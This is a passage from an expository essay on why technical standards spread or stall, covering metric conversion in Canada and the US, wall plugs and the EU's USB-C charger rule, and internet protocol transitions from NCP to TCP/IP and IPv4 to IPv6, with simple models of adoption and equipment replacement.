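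Canada also began with a voluntary policy, set out in a 1970 White Paper. A federal task force (Government of Canada, 1974) compared metric conversion to moving spaghetti, which one can pull but not push, and proposed starting with petrol pumps and shop scales. Road signs changed in September 1977. In 1985 a new government relaxed the rules for shops, and many Canadian grocers still advertise meat by the pound. Canada therefore completed the changes that a public authority could make by itself but stalled on those that depended on thousands of competing shops.

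### The United States

Congress made metric units legal in 1866 without requiring anyone to use them. In 1893 Thomas Mendenhall, the Superintendent of Weights and Measures, made the international metre and kilogram the fundamental standards for American customary units too, with the Treasury's approval (US Metric Association, *The Mendenhall Order*). The American yard has been defined as a fixed fraction of a metre ever since. The order gave science and industry a more reliable reference but made no practical difference to tradespeople such as carpenters.

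The United States had its best chance of a general switch to metric in the 1970s, while Britain and the Commonwealth were converting. A government study recommended a planned ten-year transition to mainly metric use. Congress then passed the Metric Conversion Act of 1975 but left out the ten-year period and made the process voluntary, as NIST notes. One congressional committee wanted "the marketplace—not the Congress or the Metric Board" to drive the decision, according to The Metric Maven's *The Metric Hearings of 1975* (2013). Trade unions objected that workers would have to pay for new tools.

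The Act set up a 17-member board to coordinate voluntary conversions but set no target dates for them, and the government dissolved the board in 1982. In 1988 Congress named the metric system the preferred system for trade and commerce and required federal agencies to use it, with exceptions. Private firms may still use metric or customary units.

### Why a mixture can last

A country can use two systems of measurement indefinitely. Ford, General Motors, Caterpillar and IBM all published accounts in the 1970s of converting their operations to metric. According to NIST, Ford's 2.3-litre engine was the first metric car engine that an American firm mass-produced. Firms that trade around the world belong to a metric network, while a driver in Ohio belongs to a network of American drivers, signs and speedometers that use miles, and gains almost nothing from having an engine built in metric units.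 Each group already uses the same units as the people it deals with most. Gary Carver, who ran the federal metric programme, called this arrangement the nation's "dual-system comfort zone" in a report for NIST.

A mixture of units is easier to live with when conversion is simple. Until 1959 the American inch was slightly longer than 25.4 mm and the British inch slightly shorter, a difference of about two parts in a million. That year six English-speaking countries agreed to define the inch as exactly 25.4 mm. A machinist can now convert any drawing from one system to the other without disagreement about the result, which removed one of the reasons to abandon the inch.

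Errors still occur when someone forgets to convert units. In September 1999 NASA lost the $125 million Mars Climate Orbiter. Lockheed Martin, which built the spacecraft, supplied data on the effect of its thrusters in pound-seconds. Navigators at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory read the numbers as newton-seconds, as the Los Angeles Times' *Mars Probe Lost Due to Simple Math Error* reported, and so underestimated the effect of each firing by a factor of 4.45. The spacecraft reached Mars on the wrong path.

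The Mars Climate Orbiter project's specification required metric units, but Lockheed Martin's software did not follow it. According to SpaceNews, NASA's investigators called the missed unit conversion the root cause but listed eight contributing factors, including the lack of a complete check of the navigation software. In a statement carried in SpaceRef's *Mars Climate Orbiter Team Finds Likely Cause of Loss*, NASA blamed the checks that should have caught the error. The loss of one spacecraft does not show what mixed units cost a whole economy. Most of that cost probably comes from duplicate tools, spare parts and labels, which nobody investigates.

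### Rival explanations for the American case

Conversable Economist's *Why Didn't the US Adopt the Metric System Long Ago* (2022) sets out the usual explanations, a huge home market and a dislike of foreign rules, before describing newer research. The home market matters because American firms could sell to millions of customers without converting anything. Vera adds that the country's economic weight let it keep its units in trade agreements. Canada and Mexico, both officially metric, could not impose the system on the United States when the three formed a free-trade area in 1994.

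Public opposition explains less than legal compulsion does. Brazilians rioted against the kilogram and Swedes voted five to one against driving on the right, but both governments went ahead. Americans were mostly indifferent or mildly hostile to the metric system, though Vera cites polling in which resistance grew as people became more familiar with it.

Organised opposition was more effective. Mihm (2022), in *Inching toward Modernity*, argues that the men who defeated metric bills in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries were leading engineers and industrialists, many of whom had written the country's first industrial standards. Some earlier historians had portrayed them as conservatives. Vera (2018), in *Breaking Global Standards*, also treats the mechanical engineers as a key reason for the failure. Either way, switching would have been expensive for them because their gauges,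 drawings and screw threads were all in inches. They could also organise more easily than the many people who would each have gained a little from the change. This explains the defeats up to the 1920s well, but it is less convincing for 1975, when some of the largest manufacturers were already converting.

Vera also blames a weak federal government and bad timing. John Quincy Adams considered the metric system in a report to Congress in 1821, when France had retreated from it. By the time the system was clearly prevailing, American industry was already built around the inch. The timing argument fits these dates, but the federalism argument is weaker, because Australia is also a federation and changed its road signs in a month. Mexico shows that even a compulsory law does little without a state able to enforce it. The United States of the 1970s had the inspectors and laboratories that Mexico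 had lacked in 1857, but had made no political decision to use them.

The remaining explanations are the voluntary law and the small gains for consumers. Australia also called its programme voluntary, so the label cannot explain the difference. The Australian government committed itself to the change and got each industry to set a date, while Congress removed the only deadline in the American plan. But Australia also had more to gain, as a smaller economy whose trading partners were metric or becoming so, and the comparison cannot separate the effect of the dates from the effect of that incentive. The most likely explanation is that weak incentives made Congress unwilling to set dates, and without dates American shops and road authorities had no reason to switch. Setting a date for American road signs would almost certainly work, as it did in Australia, but most drivers would gain little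 from the change, perhaps not enough to cover the cost of the signs.

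## Electrical plugs, phone chargers and the life of installed equipment

Australia could change its road signs in a month because public authorities owned them all. Wall sockets belong to millions of households and can last for decades, so a government cannot replace them all on a chosen day. Even if everyone obeys it, a rule that applies only to new products changes phones much faster than sockets, because phones are replaced sooner. The universal household plug had this disadvantage and also faced opposition.

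### National wiring before international trade

In the late nineteenth century, homes used electricity mainly for lighting. When appliances became common in the early twentieth, each country designed plugs for its own homes and had little reason to match its neighbours, because few people took appliances abroad. The IEC began work on a common plug in the early 1930s, but war interrupted it. By the time talks resumed in the 1950s, most countries had built their wiring around national plugs, according to *How standards ensure safety of world's plugs and sockets* (2025), an article from EVS, Estonia's standards body.

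A country's choice of plug could be rather accidental. The Museum of Plugs and Sockets' *Domestic socket standards* notes that Australia's plug, standard there since 1937, comes from a 1916 American design that the American manufacturers' association never approved. Britain introduced its present plug in 1947.

Earthing made the designs harder to merge. The first plugs had two pins, which completed the circuit. If a live wire came loose inside a metal appliance, the casing could give a fatal shock. A third contact, connected to the ground, carries that current away and blows a fuse. German sockets have this contact in clips at the side, French sockets have it as a pin that sticks out, and British plugs have it as a third pin. Countries also required earthing at different times. Engineers developed the earth pin in the 1920s, but it became standard in American homes only in 1971, according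 to the University of Florida.

British plugs also contain a fuse, which protects the appliance's cord. Sockets in a British home usually share a loop of cable that can carry about 30 amperes, far more than the thin cord of a lamp can take. A minister told Parliament that the European plugs then under discussion had no fuse, although other methods could provide equivalent protection (Hansard, 1993). Switching to them could therefore require changes to the wiring too.

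Differences in voltage are one reason not to have a single plug worldwide. North America mostly uses 120 volts and the European Union 230. The power of a simple heater rises with the square of the voltage, so a 1,000-watt American hair dryer would draw about 3,700 watts from a European socket and could catch fire. Different plug shapes prevent that mistake. A universal system therefore needed at least two designs, one for each voltage range.

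### The universal plug of 1986

The IEC published IEC 60906-1, its plug design for supplies of 200 to 250 volts, in September 1986. A separate standard covers 125 volts, with a plug that closely resembles the one Americans already use. In its summary of IEC 60906-1, the IEC (1986) describes a "safe, compact and practical" system rated at 16 amperes. The IEC recommends that any country needing a new or replacement system adopt the design as its only national standard.

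The plug has round pins 4.5 mm thick, with the two that carry current 19 mm apart. Insulating sleeves cover the base of those two pins, so a finger cannot touch live metal while the plug is half in. The socket has a recess and shutters. Most plugs in continental Europe have the same 19 mm spacing, so a manufacturer could make a socket that takes both old and new plugs. Such sockets would have been the easiest way to manage a transition, but the standard discourages them because they might also accept foreign plugs that are unsafe in them.

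Few countries thought they needed a replacement. Brazil and South Africa did, partly because each used several types of plug. Brazil published its version in 1998, and WorldStandards' *Type N* dates the rollout to 2007. Some Brazilian homes receive 127 volts and others 220, sometimes in the same city, and Brazil chose one socket for both. It also replaced the single 16-ampere rating with two ratings, 10 amperes with 4.0 mm pins and 20 amperes with 4.8 mm pins, and made the insulating sleeves optional.

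South Africa and Brazil are the two countries that use the universal plug. South Africa followed the IEC design exactly, so its 4.5 mm pins do not fit Brazil's 10-ampere socket, according to the Museum of Plugs and Sockets' *IEC 60906-1*.

South Africa's standards body issued the design in 1992 and made it the preferred standard in 2013, when one of its managers expected the change to take more than 20 years. WorldStandards dates the rollout to 2018. An older plug of British origin is still the most common there, and some wall plates have sockets of both kinds. Paraguay became the third country with a national standard based on the design when it published the IEC text as a voluntary standard in 2022, but there is no sign that its homes commonly have the sockets.

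### Europe's failed attempts

European governments have discussed a common plug since at least the 1970s. A 1973 directive set common safety rules for electrical equipment, but household plugs stayed under national law. In the 1990s CENELEC, the European committee for electrical standards, first judged that a common system for its 18 member countries was not worth the cost, which it put at $125 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Plugging Into New Electrical Standard Is Tough* (1994). After the European Parliament encouraged it to reconsider, it produced a design based on the IEC's.

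Bjorn Folcker, who chaired the IEC's plug committee, summed up the problem: "Everyone was in favor of the universal system, provided it was their own." The Nordic countries, France, Italy, Spain, Portugal and Ireland were enthusiastic. Plug makers in Britain, Germany and Belgium objected. The British makers complained that a change to round pins would leave them behind continental firms that already made round-pin plugs.

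In October 1996 the proposal failed in a vote. Business Standard's *Plug Is Pulled On Current Eu Plans* (1996) reported that CENELEC would not disclose who had voted against it and cited only technical reasons. Commission officials told European Voice (1996) that the technical experts had broadly agreed on a specification, but that CENELEC's commercial side had then blocked it.

Appliance makers wanted the common plug because they could then fit the same one to every product they sold in Europe. Plug makers would have had to pay for new tools, and they argued that another system would not enlarge their market and that sales would grow too slowly to repay the investment in a reasonable time. This is plausible, because people buy sockets when they build or rewire a house, and a new shape gives them no reason to buy more. Some critics suspected that the plug makers also wanted to keep foreign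 competitors out. They may have had both motives, but the evidence for protectionism comes mostly from unnamed officials and from a campaigner, Simon Hossack, who had invented an adapter for Britain's transition and stood to gain if Britain switched.

Europeans also had less to gain from a common plug than the number of systems suggests. The slim two-pin Europlug, for appliances that need little current and no earth, fits most sockets in Europe outside Britain, Ireland, Malta and Cyprus. A larger plug has side contacts for German sockets and a hole for the French earth pin. Both plugs spread without anyone having to replace a socket. In the earlier formula, they reduced q, the advantage of the new standard over the old.

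The question of a single plug came up again in 2017, when an Italian living in Britain asked the European Commission for one. The REFIT Platform's *Opinion on the submission by a citizen on Plugs and Sockets* (2017) advised against it. The Platform was a group of outside stakeholders and national governments that advised the Commission on simplifying EU law, so its figures are not the Commission's own. It estimated that a change would cost society €100 billion, create 700,000 tons of electrical waste and leave old and new systems in use together for more than 75 years. The existing plugs were safe, and one government warned that the transition might cause more electric shocks.

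The Platform did not explain how it reached the €100 billion or estimate what a common plug would save. Spread over the EU's roughly 510 million inhabitants at the time, the cost comes to about €200 per person. The added cost could be much lower if the figure includes sockets that people would have replaced anyway. Still, none of the 16 governments that commented asked for a law imposing a single plug. They had little reason to, because existing plugs were safe and adapters were cheap.

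### How long replacement takes

The Platform's 75 years is roughly what simple arithmetic predicts. Suppose that from some date all new equipment follows the new standard, and that people replace old equipment only when it wears out or they would have replaced it anyway. If the average life is L years, about 1/L of the remaining old equipment disappears each year. After t years, the share converted is:

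share converted = 1 − e^(−t/L)

Conversion reaches 90% when e^(−t/L) = 0.1, where e is about 2.718, which gives t ≈ 2.3 × L. The table uses assumed average lifetimes of 3 years for phones and 40 years for sockets.

| Equipment | Converted after 10 years | Time to 50% | Time to 90% | Time to 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phones (L = 3) | 96% | 2 years | 7 years | 14 years |
| Sockets (L = 40) | 22% | 28 years | 92 years | 184 years |

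Folcker suggested phasing in the new plug over 30 years or more to limit the cost. On these assumptions, about half the sockets would have changed after 30 years, and about 39% after South Africa's 20 years.

Under the formula, an old socket is no more likely to be replaced in a given year than a new one. If every socket instead lasted exactly 40 years, and their ages were evenly spread at the start, conversion would reach 90% after 36 years and finish after 40. The real pace is probably between the two, since electricians rewire some houses on schedule and leave others alone for generations. New building also speeds up conversion. If the number of sockets grew by 1% a year, the formula would give 90% after about 66 years instead of 92.

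A government could speed up the transition by making people replace sockets early. To reach 90% adoption in 20 years, people would have to replace old sockets after less than nine years on average, instead of 40. Most of the discarded sockets would still work. A slow transition avoids that waste, but households then need adapters for much longer.

### From a voluntary charger to a compulsory one

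In June 2009, at the Commission's urging, the main phone makers agreed to harmonise chargers for new data-enabled phones from 2011, using the micro-USB connector. Several signatories extended the agreement after it expired at the end of 2012. The Commission has credited voluntary action with cutting the number of charger types from about 30 to three. But a maker could also comply by offering an adapter, so Apple kept its own connector.

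USB-C, a connector that works either way up, appeared in 2014 and began to replace micro-USB. As the European Commission prepared possible regulation, two industry associations commissioned RPA's *Common Charger 2.0* (2019) to compare a voluntary agreement with a legal requirement. A separate study for the Commission favoured requiring USB-C on devices but found no option that was best for both consumers and the environment, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission impact assessment study suggests making USB-C connectors mandatory*.

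The EU adopted the Common Charger Directive, Directive 2022/2380, in November 2022. It has applied since 28 December 2024 to phones, tablets, headphones, cameras and several other kinds of device, and since 28 April 2026 to laptops. The European Commission's *Market developments, market fragmentation and technological progress of wired charging* (2026) lists its five requirements:

- a USB-C socket on any covered device that charges by wire;
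- support for USB Power Delivery, a common fast-charging protocol, on devices that need more than 15 watts;
- a label that describes how the device charges;
- the option to buy the device without a charger;
- a symbol on the box that shows whether a charger is inside.

Nobody had to throw away an old phone. With a three-year life, about half of the phones in use would be compliant two years after the deadline, even if none had been at the start. Many already had USB-C, so the directive mostly had to get the remaining makers to switch. A new phone also works with its own cable, whether or not other people's phones use USB-C.

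A common connector still does not guarantee that any charger works with any device. The Commission's report covers products to which the directive might be extended, such as smartwatches, drones and virtual reality headsets. More than 60% of the owners surveyed had trouble at least once when charging a device with a charger other than its own. Some manufacturers fit the USB-C socket without fully following the USB specifications, which only testing would reveal because the cable fits either way.

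The iPhone is the clearest sign that the European rule had an effect outside Europe. In October 2022 Greg Joswiak, Apple's head of marketing, said the company would have to comply. In September 2023 Apple launched the iPhone 15 with USB-C worldwide, although it could have kept its old connector outside Europe. Making two versions of the same phone can cost more than following the rules of the strictest large market everywhere, and some people expect the EU's AI rules to spread in the same way. Saudi Arabia also required USB-C, from January 2025 for phones and April 2026 for laptops, closely following the European deadlines.

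This evidence does not show how large the directive's effect was. Apple had used USB-C on laptops since 2015 and on some iPads since 2018, and most new Android phones had it before the directive passed, so the iPhone might have switched later without a law. Fast charging is also less uniform than the connector. In 2021 four Chinese manufacturers, including Huawei and Xiaomi, released their own protocol. The Commission's study found that none of the devices it examined in Europe supported this protocol, though it found a Huawei charger that worked with both protocols.

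### The worry that mandates freeze design

Opponents of the directive, especially Apple, argued that a compulsory connector would discourage innovation. The history of the voluntary agreement partly supports this argument. If the EU had made micro-USB compulsory in 2009, phone makers would have needed a change in the law before they could switch to the better USB-C connector.

Opponents also thought that consumers and the environment would gain little. *EU consumers' evidence shows innovation and environmental impacts*, a Copenhagen Economics study commissioned by Apple, estimated that a single compulsory connector would reduce the average household's cables from 5.6 to no fewer than 4.9. It valued the environmental benefit at €13 million over seven years. Apple had an interest in a low figure, but the Commission's estimates for extending the rules are also modest. For wearables such as smartwatches,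 consumers would save more than manufacturers would spend, but emissions and waste would rise slightly because the products would need redesigning and most already come without a charger.

The directive can be updated, which addresses the worry that it would freeze design. The Commission must regularly review the market and the technology, and it can change the list of devices or the technical specifications through delegated acts, without a new directive. It used this power in 2023 to update the references to the USB standards. The specifications can also improve while the connector stays the same. A revision of USB Power Delivery raised the maximum power from 100 to 240 watts, enough for many laptops that the old limit excluded.

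Manufacturers can still add other charging protocols, and a phone that charges only wirelessly does not need a USB-C socket. In its 2026 report, the Commission proposed extending the rules to seven more kinds of device but left out electric toothbrushes because USB-C sockets had failed safety tests in wet conditions.

These provisions deal well with gradual improvements but less well with a completely new connector. A firm that invents one cannot test demand by selling a phone in Europe with only that connector. It can add the new connector beside USB-C, as Apple does with its magnetic one on many laptops, but a phone has little room for a second socket. The firm would have to prove its design in other markets or persuade the Commission in advance. Nobody can say how much innovation this prevents, since a connector that no firm develops leaves no record. The loss is probably small while USB-C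 can still be improved, and will grow after that.

### The other end of the cable

Countries that could not agree on a wall plug agreed on the connector at the appliance end of the cord. The IEC published its standard for detachable appliance connectors, now called IEC 60320, in 1970. It covers several shapes for different currents, including the three-pin connector on the back of most desktop computers. Cords built to it are widely used, according to the Museum of Plugs and Sockets' *Appliance connectors*. The European edition listed in CENELEC's *EN 60320-1:1996/A1:1996* (1996) was identical to the IEC text and supported the low-voltage directive, which excludes household plugs.

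It probably met less resistance mainly because nobody had to replace their wall sockets. A computer maker can build one machine for the whole world and pack it with a British-plug cord for Britain or a German-plug cord for Germany. Because the maker chooses both the socket on the machine and the cord, the two match from the first sale, and the maker saves money without waiting for any other firm. National plug makers lose nothing, because every cord still needs a local plug.

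The connector's shape does not show which voltage an appliance needs, so someone who moves abroad with a 120-volt machine can destroy it by plugging it in with a local cord. Many computers avoid this problem because their power supplies accept anything from 100 to 240 volts. Their owners can buy a new cord for a few euros without changing the wall sockets.

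## Internet protocols and compatibility with older systems

A power cord with a local plug is a simple converter, since it lets one machine work with many countries' sockets. Converters let people keep their existing equipment, but they can also leave people with little reason to replace it. Engineers used converters in two changes to the internet's protocols, the rules by which computers exchange data. One change finished within six months of its deadline, and the other is about half complete after thirty years.

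### The ARPANET switch of 1983

The US Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) opened a research network, the ARPANET, in 1969. It sent data in packets, small blocks that travel separately, and the receiving computer put them back together. The network's first protocol, NCP, did not suit the radio and satellite networks that ARPA built later, so ARPA's researchers developed TCP/IP, which can carry packets across different kinds of networks. IP puts an address on each packet, and TCP makes sure they all arrive and puts them in order.

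*NCP/TCP transition plan* (Postel, 1981) set a deadline of 1 January 1983 for the ARPANET's roughly 200 host computers to switch from NCP to TCP. Until then, a host could run both protocols, and a few relay hosts linked machines that had only one to machines that had only the other. For example, a user on a TCP-only machine could log in to a relay and connect from there to an NCP-only machine.

Postel worried that the relays would be overloaded. As a rough measure of demand, he multiplied the number of NCP-only hosts by the number of TCP-only hosts. An even split of 200 hosts would give 100 × 100 = 10,000. Because he expected many hosts to run both protocols, his forecast peaked at 3,825, in September 1982. The relays would close on the same day as NCP, so hosts could not use them to put off the switch to TCP indefinitely.

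Many hosts were late to switch to TCP. In *Who Talks TCP?*, Smallberg (1982) tried to reach every listed host on 7 December and found that 83 of 315 accepted a remote login over TCP. When Smallberg (1983) repeated the survey on 11 January, 171 of 323 did. Among hosts that were up and reachable, the share rose from 34% to 69% in five weeks.

The deadline worked because ARPA could enforce it. In *Question*, a post to an internet history mailing list, Malis (2020) recalled writing the filter that made the network drop NCP packets. He spent New Year's Day turning off NCP host by host and taking calls from unhappy site managers. He told them how to apply to ARPA for an exemption. Alex McKenzie, another ARPANET veteran, wrote that the conversion was complete by June.

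As with Sweden's change to driving on the right, one authority controlled the whole network. In the adoption formula, the filter cut the value of staying on the old standard to zero. But the ARPANET had only a few hundred hosts. *Planning for Protocol Adoption and Subsequent Transitions* (Thaler, 2017) considers a single switching day impractical or even impossible when many organisations have to change.

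### TCP/IP against OSI

In the 1980s most governments and large computer firms expected Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), rather than the Internet protocols, to connect the world's computers. ISO had begun work on OSI in 1977. IEEE Spectrum's *OSI*, a history of the project, lists IBM, Honeywell, the European Economic Community and governments on three continents among its backers. General Motors wanted OSI because its dozens of plants and hundreds of suppliers used largely incompatible machines.

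OSI's designers divided communication into seven layers, from cables at the bottom to applications such as email at the top, so that separate committees could work on each. Every standard had to pass four stages of approval. Telephone engineers wanted the network to set up a path for each exchange before sending data, as in a phone call, while many computer engineers wanted each packet to travel independently. The committees included both designs as options, which made OSI larger and more complex.

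ARPA paid for programmers to build TCP/IP into popular operating systems, including the University of California, Berkeley's version of Unix. Anyone could implement TCP/IP for free, but a firm that wanted to build OSI products had to buy the standards from ISO on paper, one copy at a time. An IBM engineer in France recalled TCP/IP as "free, available, you just have to load it" and OSI as more complete but expensive.

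In 1988 the US Department of Commerce ordered federal agencies to buy networks that used OSI, a requirement that took effect on 15 August 1990, according to NIST. But *Not Just GOSIP Anymore* (Bradner 1994) noted that the use of other protocols, above all TCP/IP, kept growing. Observers told the trade publication Tech Monitor that agencies had never unwrapped most of the OSI technology they bought. That is hearsay, but it fits the government's decision to set up a panel to find out why the policy was not working.

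The panel proposed ending the mandate and treating IETF standards equally. According to NASA's *IETF29 FIRP Slides*, the proposal received 81 comments. American organisations favoured it by two to one, while foreign commenters opposed it by three to one. NIST's *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publications (FIPS) 146-2* (1995) then removed the requirement to specify OSI. The mandate had made OSI a legal requirement, but OSI was little used. The mandate applied to what agencies bought and did not stop them from using other protocols, whereas ARPA could cut off a host that kept using NCP.

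People who took part give different reasons for OSI's loss. Thaler and Aboba (2008), in *What Makes for a Successful Protocol?*, stress TCP/IP's free code. They note that TCP/IP also beat IPX, a protocol from the software firm Novell that was arguably better designed but had no open code. Chiappa (2013), in *OSI*, a mailing-list reply to the Spectrum article, thought the article dwelt too much on committees and too little on TCP/IP's head start in users. These explanations are compatible, because free code was one way TCP/IP gained that head start. But OSI and TCP/IP competed only once, so nobody can say how much each factor mattered.

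TCP/IP and OSI both relied on government support, so that support does not by itself explain why TCP/IP won. ARPA spent public money on working TCP/IP software and a network where people could use it, while OSI's government sponsors mostly helped write the standards and promised to buy the products later.

### Why IPv4 ran short of addresses

IPv4, the version of IP that won, uses addresses of 32 binary digits, or bits. That allows 2³² addresses, about 4.3 billion, which seemed ample for a research network. By 1990 the internet was doubling in size every year. Registries gave out addresses in three block sizes, and an organisation that needed a thousand addresses usually took a middle-sized block of 65,536, because the smallest held only 256. Huston (2025) writes in *How We Measure* that the middle-sized blocks were on course to run out in 1994.

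The IETF dealt with the immediate problem by letting registries give out address blocks of more varied sizes, and it began to design a successor to IPv4. According to *IP Addresses through 2025* (Huston, 2026), its planners in about 1992 already allowed for as many devices as there are today. *Internet Protocol, Version 6 (IPv6) Specification* (Deering and Hinden, 1995) set out the resulting protocol, IPv6, in December 1995. IPv6 uses 128-bit addresses, which allows for about 3.4 × 10³⁸ addresses.

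A machine that has only IPv4 cannot exchange packets directly with one that has only IPv6. An IPv4 packet has 32 bits for the destination, so it cannot hold a 128-bit IPv6 address. Any successor with longer addresses would have had this problem, because the software on existing machines could not write them. Engineers looked for a protocol that would be compatible with IPv4 as it was, but according to APNIC none of these designs was workable.

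The first transition plan, published in 1996, therefore called for each machine to add IPv6 and keep IPv4. Operators would retire IPv4 once everyone had both. When a website offers both, the browser generally chooses IPv6 if it is about as fast. But an operator has to run two networks and still needs addresses for the IPv4 network, so the operator saves little until almost everyone else has moved to IPv6 too.

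Other operators give their customers only IPv6 and translate at the edge of the network, where a machine rewrites the packets so that a phone with no IPv4 address can open an IPv4-only site. Companies such as Cloudflare, which deliver web pages on behalf of site owners, can present a site over both protocols even if the owner's server uses just one.

### How converters change the adoption decision

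The earlier adoption formula assumed that users of the two standards could not reach each other. Suppose instead that a converter provides a fraction k of the benefit of being compatible with the other group. With no converter k is 0, and with a perfect one it is 1. The two choices are now worth:

- staying: b(1 − n) + kbn
- switching: q + bn + kb(1 − n) − c

Subtracting the first from the second gives q − c + b(1 − k)(2n − 1). Setting this to zero gives the new tipping point:

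n = 1/2 + (c − q)/(2b(1 − k))

| Adopter (b = 10) | No converter (k = 0) | k = 0.5 | k = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small advantage, old equipment (q = 3, c = 5) | 60% | 70% | 100% |
| Large advantage, old equipment (q = 7, c = 5) | 40% | 30% | 0% |
| Small advantage, no old equipment (q = 3, c = 0) | 35% | 20% | below 0% |

In the first row, a good converter prevents the switch. With k = 0.8, an adopter breaks even only if everyone else has already switched. In the second row, the same converter removes the need to wait, because early adopters can still reach the old network. A better converter always moves the tipping point away from 50%, up if c is greater than q and down if q is greater.

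When converters are good, adoption therefore depends only on private gain. Dual operation comes close to k = 1, since a machine with both protocols can reach everyone and everyone can still reach it. The network term then disappears, and each operator only compares q with c. Thaler likewise says that deploying IPv6 brought no network effect because everyone already had IPv4.

That would do no harm if q included all the benefits of switching, but q leaves out the saving from turning IPv4 off. An operator that adopts IPv6 slightly hastens the day when other operators can turn IPv4 off, but gets almost nothing for doing so.

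A converter could do more for adoption if it helped only those who switch. If those who switch get k = 0.8 and those who stay get 0, the tipping point in the first row falls from 60% to 33%. Translators for IPv6 come close to this technically, because someone with only IPv4 generally cannot open a site that has only IPv6. But site owners do not want to turn visitors away, so they keep an IPv4 address, and people who stay on IPv4 lose nothing.

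### How address sharing made waiting cheap

Network address translation (NAT) mainly lets many devices share one IPv4 address, rather than converting between IPv4 and IPv6. Inside a home, each phone and laptop has a private address that doesn't work on the wider internet. When a laptop requests a web page, the router replaces the private address with its own public one and gives the connection a port number. The reply comes back to the same port, and the router uses the port number to send it to the right device. One address has about 65,000 port numbers, enough for many households, and some internet providers now use a second layer of NAT to share one address among several customers.

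In the formula, translation between IPv4 and IPv6 raises k, while NAT lowers q because IPv6's main advantage is its supply of addresses. The two effects can reinforce each other. Suppose b = 10, c = 5 and k = 0.8. If the shortage of addresses makes IPv6 worth q = 7, operators will adopt it without waiting for others to do so. If NAT eases the shortage so that q falls to 3, the tipping point rises from 0% to 100%.

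NAT spread quickly because a household or firm could install it without asking anyone and benefit at once. Thaler and Aboba use it as their main example of a technology that needs no coordination. But outside machines cannot easily start a connection to a device behind a NAT, which causes trouble for some internet calls and games. Engineers devised workarounds, and each one reduced the need for IPv6 a little. The Internet Architecture Board, a committee that advises the IETF, had recommended treating such workarounds as temporary and planning how to end them.

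Some early supporters of IPv6 lost the trust of some engineers by predicting that IPv4 addresses would run out years sooner than they did and by exaggerating the new protocol's security. Thaler judged that tax incentives in South Korea and Japan and legal requirements in Belgium and Singapore had little effect. Deployment did not grow substantially until a few years after regional registries had used up their free IPv4 addresses.

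Large websites also feared that turning on IPv6 would drive away users whose equipment handled it badly. On World IPv6 Day in 2011, competing companies turned it on together for 24 hours, so none of them risked losing those users to the others. They had agreed to turn it off afterwards, but some found no problems and left it on. A year later, participants in World IPv6 Launch turned it on permanently, and large internet providers aimed to connect at least 1% of their users over IPv6.

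New networks had less reason to delay adopting IPv6. APNIC says established providers wanted a return on what they had already spent on IPv4, while newcomers could save money by starting with IPv6. APNIC's main example is Reliance Jio, an Indian mobile operator. Jio fits the third row of the table above, where a good converter lowers the tipping point below zero.

### How far IPv6 had spread by 2026

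The worldwide IPv6 figures of 50% from Google and 42% from APNIC measure slightly different things. APNIC counts a user as IPv6-capable if their device can fetch an item available only over IPv6 (*How we measure*, 2025). It separately counts users who use IPv6 when a site offers both IPv4 and IPv6. Google's services offer both, so its figure is more comparable to the second count. APNIC's weighting by country probably explains most of the gap.

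Country figures vary widely around these averages. A user in the IPFire Community thread *Google reported that they have more than 50% of IPv6 traffic* put Germany at about 78%, apparently from Google's statistics. APNIC's *IPv6 capability reaches 50% in the Asia Pacific region* (2025) reported that the region had passed 50%, a year before Google's worldwide figure did. In the Netherlands, by contrast, a Hacker News commenter complained that the mobile operator Odido still did not support IPv6 after promising it for years.

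| Area and date | Share | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| World, 28 March 2026 | 50.10% | Google's users who connect over IPv6 (Ford) |
| World, 23 April 2026 | 42% | Internet users able to use IPv6, weighted by country (APNIC) |
| Asia-Pacific, April 2025 | Over 50% | The same measure for 56 economies (APNIC) |
| Germany, 2026 | About 78% | A forum user's figure, apparently from Google (IPFire Community) |

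Jordi Palet, the commenter on APNIC's article, guesses that including China would raise Google's share to between 65% and 75%. That is hard to reconcile with APNIC's figure, which includes China at its full weight and is still lower than Google's.

Google's share first passed half on a Saturday, and it tends to be higher at weekends. Another Hacker News commenter inferred that company networks are behind home and mobile networks. Another reader of APNIC's article noted that both measures have risen by about 10 percentage points every three years since 2018. At that rate Google's share would reach 90% in about 2038, but old company networks could slow the end of the transition.

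### What the internet's engineers recommend

RFC 5218, by Thaler and Aboba, compares protocols that succeeded with ones that failed. Two factors mattered most at the start. The protocol had to meet a real need, preferably with benefits that outweighed the burden of changing for every organisation that had to change. It also had to benefit early adopters before the rest of the internet adopted it. When competing protocols were equal on both counts, the one with free code and open specifications tended to win.

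Technical quality made little difference to whether a protocol caught on at first. WEP, an early encryption method for Wi-Fi, had serious flaws but spread because the owner of a wireless network could turn it on alone and had no alternative. Multicast, an efficient way to send one video stream to many viewers, needed support from every router between the sender and each viewer, and it failed on the wider internet. Design matters more once a protocol has succeeded. A protocol can grow beyond its original purpose more easily if it has room for extensions, no built-in limit on size and adequate security.

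These conclusions come from eight case studies, and Thaler and Aboba already knew how each had turned out. They did not count how many failed protocols had the same advantages. Their two main factors are still useful because they correspond to terms in the formula. Meeting a real need raises q, and an early benefit makes switching worthwhile while n is near zero.

Thaler's later paper, RFC 8170, covers the move from an old protocol to a new one. If the two are incompatible and too many parties are involved for a single switching day, they have to coexist. Coexistence means paying for both, and the longer it lasts, the more new equipment people may install for the old protocol. He recommends that a transition plan include:

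- a survey of what people already use;
- the incentives of each party that has to act;
- phases, with conditions for moving to the next one;
- a way to measure success;
- a fallback if something goes wrong;
- a way to tell everyone affected and hear their objections.

He adds that planners who rely on converters should plan how to stop using them. Postel did this for the ARPANET by closing the relays on the day of the switch. The 1996 IPv6 plan expected operators to retire IPv4 over time but gave them no particular reason to do so.

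A change in default settings revived one stalled protocol. Explicit Congestion Notification lets a router signal that it is overloaded instead of dropping packets. In the early 2000s it made some home routers crash, so firewalls began to block it. Makers of server software later set their systems to use it only when the other computer asked, which carried almost no risk. Support among the million most popular web servers grew from near zero in 2008 to 65% in late 2014, but routers still had to start sending the signals.

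### Two security protocols

HTTPS and DNSSEC, two protocols that make the internet more secure, are a useful test of this advice. HTTPS encrypts traffic between a browser and a website, and the site presents a certificate to prove that it controls its domain name. The browser company Netscape introduced it in the mid-1990s, but twenty years later people still loaded most web pages without encryption. Site owners usually had to buy a certificate, install it and remember to renew it.

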